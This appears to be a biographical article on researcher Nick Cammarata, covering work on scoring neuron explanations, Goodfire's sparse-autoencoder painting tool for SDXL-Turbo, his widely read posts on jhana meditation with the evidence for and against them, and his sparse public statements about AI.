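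Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, noticed that OpenAI's data lists the strongly activating test passages first. On a sample of 400 neurons, a rule that ignores the explanation and predicts activity in the first five passages had a correlation of 0.227, compared with 0.160 for GPT-4's simulations. Chen chose the rule after seeing the data, which somewhat favors it. In another test, on ordinary text cut at random points, a commercial model scored 0.331 with the real explanations and 0.013 with shuffled ones. That test doesn't support the 2023 scores, because its explanations were for 49 features from a sparse autoencoder rather than neurons, but it shows that a written explanation can carry real information about a feature.

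Scores also vary with choices unrelated to the network. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) found that the random choice of example passages accounted for 59% of the variation in simulation scores for one small language model. Researchers often use such scores to compare sparse autoencoder designs, but the design accounted for less than 7% of the variation.

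### Newer ways of explaining activations

The research group EleutherAI later made the method cheaper, estimating that explaining 1.5 million GPT-2 features with its software would cost about $1,300, compared with about $200,000 for earlier methods. *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* (2025) proposes skipping the written explanation and judging a feature directly from the texts that activate it, so that a badly worded description doesn't count against the feature.

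Other researchers have trained models specifically to explain model internals. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025), an eight-billion-parameter model trained to describe its own features did better than a trained model with 70 billion parameters. The advantage seems to come from the similarity between the activations of the explaining model and those of the model under study. In *Activation Oracles* (2025), Karvonen, Chua and colleagues trained models to answer questions about their own activations. These models matched or beat the best existing methods on auditing tests, in which researchers try to uncover what a model has learned.

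Anthropic's natural language autoencoders come closest to the original design. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes one model that turns an activation into text and another that tries to reconstruct the activation from that text. Bills and his colleagues had also judged explanations by how well a model could work back from them to activations, but they used GPT-4 without training it for the task. Two of Bills's co-authors, Dan Mossing and Jeff Wu, also worked on the Anthropic paper. A serious flaw of the newer method is that its descriptions include false claims about the text the model has read. According to *From Correlation to Cause* (2026), these claims do not become less frequent with training.

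By November 2026, researchers were studying weights as well as activations. *Qwen 3.8 27B on my laptop can interpret model weights, too* (Willison, 2026) describes a study in which frontier models, particularly GPT-6 Astra, interpreted and modified a network's weights given to them as text.

### Painting with features

Cammarata returned to image research at Goodfire. The company's *Painting with concepts using diffusion model latents* introduced Paint With Ember, a tool for creating a picture by painting concepts such as "boat" onto a canvas. The painted concepts control the activations of SDXL-Turbo, an image generator with 3.5 billion parameters. The aim was to find out whether features found inside such a model could give people finer control than a written prompt.

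The tool works on a layer where SDXL-Turbo determines the image's overall composition. At this layer, the model represents the image as a 16 by 16 grid of patches, each described by a list of 1,280 numbers. Goodfire used a sparse autoencoder to break these lists down into a set of 10,240 features.

A sparse autoencoder has two parts. The encoder calculates how strongly each feature is present:

f = σ(W(x − b) + c)

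Here x is the list of activations, W is a grid of learned weights, b and c are learned constants, and σ is a function that sets most of the results to zero. The decoder rebuilds x from the features' strengths and directions, using the same weighted sum as in Gorton's study. Training makes the result as close to x as possible. Without a limit on active features, the network would have so many available that it could reconstruct the activations without separating them into anything meaningful.

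Goodfire's version kept an average of ten features per patch, though the number varied by patch. Some features were surprisingly specific, such as one for Munch's *The Scream*, and others represented actions. When the team added a feature for hands on a distressed face to a picture of a monkey, the monkey put its paws to its face.

Hundreds of features can be active across one image, too many for a person to adjust separately. Goodfire therefore grouped them with non-negative matrix factorization, a method that approximates one large table of numbers as the product of two smaller ones:

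F ≈ P × C

F contains the strength of every feature in every patch, P contains the strength of each concept in each patch, and C lists the features that make up each concept. If "dog" in C is 0.7 of a fur feature and 0.3 of a snout feature, a patch with a dog strength of 2 gets 1.4 of fur and 0.6 of snout. Painting a dog changes the numbers in P for the patches under the brush, and dragging it moves those numbers to other patches. Because none of the numbers can be negative, concepts can add features but can't cancel each other out. Three to eight concepts per image usually gave the most intuitive results.

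The "cat head" example shows why the grouping was necessary. The autoencoder had separate features for cat eyes, close-ups of cat faces and the fur around them, but none for a whole cat head. Painting with the blend of features found by factorization produced a recognisable cat head, while using only the strongest feature in that blend produced an odd creature. A sparse autoencoder's feature can therefore be narrower than the concept a person has in mind, just as a neuron can be. But this is one pair of pictures, and Goodfire didn't report how often a blend works better across many concepts.

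The same is true of most of the evidence. The piece launched a product by Goodfire, a company that sells interpretability, and it relies mainly on successful examples. It gives no success rates for painting, dragging or editing, although Goodfire released the autoencoder so that others could test it. To label the features, the company adapted the automated method from the 2023 OpenAI paper, giving Claude 3.7 Sonnet three generated images for each feature. It acknowledged that the labels for features representing position, such as the corners of an image, were often misleading.

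The piece's citation lists eight authors, with Cammarata first, while Goodfire's list of company posts names five. There is no detailed account of who did what, so his role is less clear than in the OpenAI papers. The grouping method came from earlier work by Olah and colleagues, and academic researchers had already trained sparse autoencoders on the same layer.

*One-Step is Enough* (Surkov, Wendler and colleagues, 2024) offers better measurements. It describes a painting app the researchers built and a benchmark of nearly 300 examples in nine categories, such as changing an object or its colour. They moved features from one image into another as the model generated it, then measured how closely the result matched the requested change and how much else had changed. Sparse features gave finer control than individual neurons. This is consistent with Cammarata's later argument that most neurons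 have an understandable function, since a neuron can be easy to understand but work poorly for editing.

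## His public statements on meditation, minds and AI

Many people know Cammarata for his posts about meditation rather than his research. Posting as @nickcammarata, he has described states of bliss called jhanas that he says he can enter at will. His posts helped popularize this little-known Buddhist practice among San Francisco Bay Area technologists. His views on AI are harder to establish.

### What the jhanas are

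A meditator enters the eight jhanas in order by concentrating on one thing, such as the breath. The writer Sasha Chapin, in *Pure Pleasure Isn't What You Want, or, Notes on the Jhānas*, describes a common way into the first. The meditator notices a pleasant sensation and concentrates on it. Feeling good is itself pleasant, so the pleasure builds until it is intense.

The first jhana is the most euphoric. The euphoria gives way to joy in the second, contentment in the third and a deep calm in the fourth. In the last four, awareness of the body fades, and by the eighth the meditator is barely conscious of anything.

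Buddhists disagree about how hard it is to reach jhana. A fifth-century manual, the *Visuddhimagga*, puts the odds of success at each step at one in a hundred or a thousand. In the 1980s the nun Ayya Khema began teaching an easier version based on older scriptures. Later teachers, including Leigh Brasington and Rob Burbea, focused on the first four states in a form known as "light jhanas," which some meditators consider a watered-down imitation. Cammarata has recommended Brasington's book and Burbea's talks, so he probably means the lighter form when he calls jhana accessible.

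### What Cammarata reported

Cammarata heard about the jhanas through the Qualia Research Institute, a network of consciousness researchers. Its co-founder Andrés Gómez Emilsson thinks extreme states could help explain ordinary experience, much as black holes help physicists understand matter. In a 2024 article for the magazine Asterisk, Nadia Asparouhova wrote that Cammarata tried and failed for several years to reach a jhana. He then turned to other kinds of meditation, which quieted his inner voice, and reached the first jhana in the summer of 2021.

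No one he knew had written about the jhanas, so he began posting about them. He called them "clean joy" and the "freest of free lunches." But Bajekal (2024) reported in *The Pursuit of Happiness*, a TIME article, that he had needed about 1,000 hours of solo practice, or an hour a day for nearly three years. A teacher might have shortened this. He told her that once he had learned, he could enter the state in ten seconds and feel joy for five hours.

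He also told Bajekal that he had probably been happier than 99% of people before he started. His experience may therefore be a poor guide to what other people would feel.

### How the posts spread

The posts first became popular in a loose online community, sometimes called "This Part of Twitter," whose members take feelings and introspection seriously. In October 2022 Scott Alexander wrote about them on his blog, Astral Codex Ten. Lady Red Beacham, another Twitter user, started a Discord group for people curious about jhana, which grew to over 400 members. Many members had been meditating without instruction and realised only after reading Cammarata's posts that they had already experienced jhanas.

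Stephen Zerfas, a former software engineer, had a similar experience. He entered a euphoric state on a retreat, learned to repeat it and practised daily for two years without knowing what it was. He recognised it when he read Cammarata's posts, and later co-founded Jhourney, which teaches jhana on week-long retreats. Cammarata is a minor investor in the company.

These accounts are useful evidence because they describe experiences from before the posts. Cammarata can't have caused those experiences by telling people what to expect, though he may have influenced how people remembered them. His investment gives him a financial interest in what he says about jhana now, but it doesn't explain his early posts, since Zerfas learned what jhana was from reading them.

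### Pleasure without craving

Alexander was interested in the distinction between how pleasant an experience is and how strongly it makes a person want to repeat it. The two usually go together, but Cammarata had posted that jhana was far better than casual sex, and that he nevertheless didn't do it much and usually forgot he could. If he was right, jhana is extremely pleasant but hardly reinforcing, and Alexander didn't think the usual models of reward could explain this.

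Cammarata answered that he had had enough. He compared pleasure to water, which a very thirsty person will do anything to get but someone who has drunk plenty finds merely nice. He wrote that before jhana he was always thirsty for feeling good. He repeated the comparison when he told Asparouhova in 2024 that he rarely practised any more.

One of Alexander's readers suggested checking whether people who learn jhana cut back on other pleasures. Cammarata replied that he had stopped eating desserts when he was practising a lot each day. A change in diet is a better kind of evidence than a description of bliss, because other people can observe it. But another reader pointed out that people often change their habits at certain ages anyway, and Cammarata agreed that the changes had not been very radical.

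Chapin's experience supports only part of Cammarata's account. He learned jhana partly from Cammarata and found it astonishingly pleasurable, but he was bored after about two months. He told Alexander that it had never really changed his desire for other pleasures. He thinks pleasure alone soon becomes monotonous because people also want security, purpose and novelty. That would explain why practitioners lose interest in jhana, even if it doesn't reduce their cravings.

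Zerfas offered a biological explanation for why jhana isn't addictive. A neuroscientist at Jhourney had told him that drugs are less addictive when they raise dopamine, a chemical involved in reward, more gradually. He concluded that jhana must not raise dopamine quickly. But he inferred this from the lack of addiction, so he can't also use it to explain that lack.

Another explanation, from traditional Buddhism, is that a person's desires have to quieten before jhana is possible. If so, Cammarata may have partly reversed cause and effect.

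### Whether to believe the reports

The response to Alexander's essay was unusually hostile. In *Highlights From The Comments On Jhanas*, on Astral Codex Ten, he counted 21 readers who said they had experienced jhana and seven who were fairly sure it wasn't real as described. People who have had a strange experience are more likely to comment on it, so the count doesn't show how common jhana is.

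One sceptic compared the claims to telekinesis, except that an outsider could test a person who claimed to move objects. People who say they can enter jhana also gain attention for an achievement nobody can check. Another reader, who had meditated a lot, suspected that people remember such experiences as better than they were. Cammarata could compare his labels for curve images with a neuron's recorded activations, but there is no comparable record for his jhanas.

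Alexander thought the state was "probably real." He argued that doctors believe patients who report migraines, and most people accept that the drug MDMA causes bliss, though in both cases the evidence is mainly what people say. He also argued that intense pleasure, unlike telekinesis, would not break the known laws of physics.

The pseudonymous blogger Resident Contrarian replied that many people can report inner states they don't have. His examples were online communities whose members claim multiple personalities or illnesses that doctors can't diagnose. Alexander answered in *Contra Resident Contrarian On Unfalsifiable Internal States* (Astral Codex Ten, November 2022) that most such people are probably not lying. Pain with a psychological cause still hurts, for example. He added that Resident Contrarian's confidence that he could spot liars was itself a claim about a mental ability that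 nobody else could check.

Alexander's reply is persuasive against the charge of dishonesty, but it weakens the argument that the number of people reporting jhana supports Cammarata's account. If expectation can produce a real experience, then reports from people who reached jhana after reading about it are not independent evidence of what Cammarata felt.

*The Spiral of Attention, Arousal, and Release*, a December 2024 interview study from outside his online circle, offers some support. It compares jhana with speaking in tongues. The jhana practitioners interviewed also described a feedback loop, in which joy and calm helped them concentrate and concentration brought more joy. However, people can use the word "jhana" for very different experiences. Benjamin Todd, one of the readers Alexander quoted, said several teachers had told him he had been in jhana, but it had felt only "kinda nice."

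Cammarata is a good source on whether jhana feels blissful to him, but a weaker one on whether it changed his cravings, and weaker still on how easily other people could learn it. In Astral Codex Ten's *Can People Be Honestly Wrong About Their Own Experiences?*, Alexander discussed a similar case, in which people say they are no longer angry with their father but storm off whenever someone mentions him. They may be right that they feel no anger and still be wrong about how they react.

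### Brain studies of other meditators

A brain scan can test some simpler explanations for what someone reports, though it can't establish how happy they are. In *Case Study of Ecstatic Meditation*, Hagerty, Isaacs and colleagues (2013) studied one man with about 6,000 hours of practice. A reader of Alexander's essay identified him as Brasington, one of the paper's authors. The researchers used EEG, which records electrical activity through the scalp, and later functional MRI, which tracks changes in blood oxygen as a sign of brain activity.

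In the scanner, the man rested, concentrated on his breath and then moved through the second to fifth jhanas, clicking a mouse as he reached each one. He skipped the first jhana because it made his head move, and the researchers excluded it from the EEG analysis for a similar reason. The study therefore has no usable data on the most euphoric jhana, which was also the first one Cammarata reached.

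In the second jhana, activity rose in the nucleus accumbens, part of the brain's reward system. Activity fell in areas involved in movement, sight and hearing, so the man was probably not creating the pleasure by rocking slightly or picturing a happy memory. But activity in the nucleus accumbens was back near its resting level by the third jhana, which meditators describe as equally joyful.

The rise was also only moderate, although the man compared the second jhana to opening a birthday gift and finding what he most wanted. Hagerty and colleagues suggested that a small reward signal feels stronger when the rest of the brain is quiet. This is plausible, but they didn't test it. They also recorded the states in a fixed order, which makes it hard to separate the effect of each jhana from the effect of time in the scanner.

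Dennison's *The Human Default Consciousness and Its Disruption* (2019) used EEG on a larger group, 29 meditators by Asterisk's count. Asparouhova wrote that their brain activity resembled non-REM sleep, a stronger claim than Dennison made. Fell, von Wrede and Cox, epilepsy researchers at the University of Bonn, had interpreted his results similarly in a 2019 commentary. In his *Response* (2020), Dennison wrote that the waves were "reminiscent, but only reminiscent" of sleep. Short bursts called spindles differed enough from those in sleep to suggest a different mechanism.

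Much of the newer research comes from Matthew Sacchet's group at Massachusetts General Hospital and Harvard Medical School. Its 2023 case study found distinctive brain activity in one meditator. *Within‐subject reliability of brain networks during advanced meditation* (2024) uses 27 scans, made over five days, of one person with about 23,000 hours of practice. *Dynamic brain states underlying advanced concentrative absorption meditation* (Treves, Yang and colleagues, 2025) also uses 27 runs from a single meditator, probably the same one, and identifies three brain states that differed between jhana and ordinary mental tasks. Repeated scans of one person can show whether a pattern is stable in that person, but not whether other people have it.

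The group then scanned 20 meditators, who averaged about 20,500 hours of practice. In *The neuroscience of highly stable, positive, and refined states of consciousness*, Yang, Potash and colleagues (2025) compared all eight jhanas with the ordinary tasks of recalling the past week and counting down from 10,000 in fives. They did not use rest as the comparison because experienced meditators might slip into meditation while resting. Even so, some participants reported a little jhana during the tasks.

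Yang and colleagues measured how closely activity at each point in the brain matched activity at neighbouring points. During jhana, this local synchrony fell in frontal areas associated with planning and narrative thought, and rose in areas further back that process the senses. The results are better evidence of a distinct state than any single case would be.

But they do not confirm the 2013 finding about reward. Local synchrony fell in the orbitofrontal cortex, whereas activity in part of that region had risen in the 2013 subject. The two studies used different measures and comparisons, so the results do not directly contradict each other. Yang and colleagues suggested that jhana might improve mental health more than ordinary mindfulness does, but acknowledged that nobody had run the trials needed to find out.

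Another preprint, *Meditative absorption shifts brain dynamics toward criticality* (2025), links jhana to a balance between order and chaos in brain activity. It presents this balance as a possible marker of alertness with little sensory content, which is a separate matter from why the early jhanas feel so good.

### Whether beginners can reach them

The people in the brain-imaging studies had at least six times as much practice as Cammarata reported, or averaged far more. Yang and colleagues classified 18 of their participants as practising an intermediate form of jhana and two as practising a deep form. It is unclear how closely either form resembles the light jhanas that Cammarata and many beginners learn.

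The main evidence that beginners can succeed comes from Jhourney. Zerfas had hoped that about 30% of people on its retreats would reach a jhana, but by the company's count 70% did, with fewer than 40 hours of practice. The participants were customers willing to spend a week trying, Jhourney has a commercial reason to count generously, and there was no comparison group.

The teaching method makes the 70% figure harder to interpret. According to Every's *what jhana meditation feels like*, facilitators interview people in detail about what they felt and use the answers to suggest what to try next. This may be good teaching, but it could also lead people to describe an ordinary pleasant feeling in the terms they have just learned. It is unclear whether the figure reflects the judgment of the facilitators, the customers or both.

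Asparouhova's experience is some evidence against that explanation. She had avoided reading descriptions of the states, but felt intense euphoria in her first hour of practice on a Jhourney retreat. In her guide *How to do the jhanas* (2024), she estimated that she had meditated for about 30 hours in her life before that. She doubted at first that it was jhana, but Zerfas confirmed it the next day after asking her more questions. Her case suggests that some beginners can have a powerful experience quickly, but it doesn't suggest that 70% of them will.

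### What he has said about AI

Cammarata made one of his few dated comments on the use of interpretability in Goodfire's August 2024 funding announcement. He said there was "a critical gap right now between frontier research and practical usage" of interpretability methods, and that Goodfire had the best team to close it. According to Deng, interpretability-based methods could reduce the need for retraining and trial-and-error prompting.

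Cammarata didn't explain in the announcement what had caused the gap or which methods were ready to use. Goodfire published the comment to promote itself, so it is weak evidence of how the company compared with its rivals. But it does show that he cared about applying interpretability as well as advancing the research.

His October 2026 essay is a much fuller statement, but it is mainly about how networks work. He is optimistic there about understanding neurons, which is compatible with what he said in 2024, since a method can be useful before anyone understands a whole network.

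He compared CLIP's neurons with those in the human brain in terms of what they respond to, but it is unclear whether he thinks a neural network could have experiences.

His views on the dangers of AI are also unclear. Bajekal called him an AI safety researcher in 2024, but he is not known to have said how dangerous he expects AI to become or what he thinks companies and governments should do about it.
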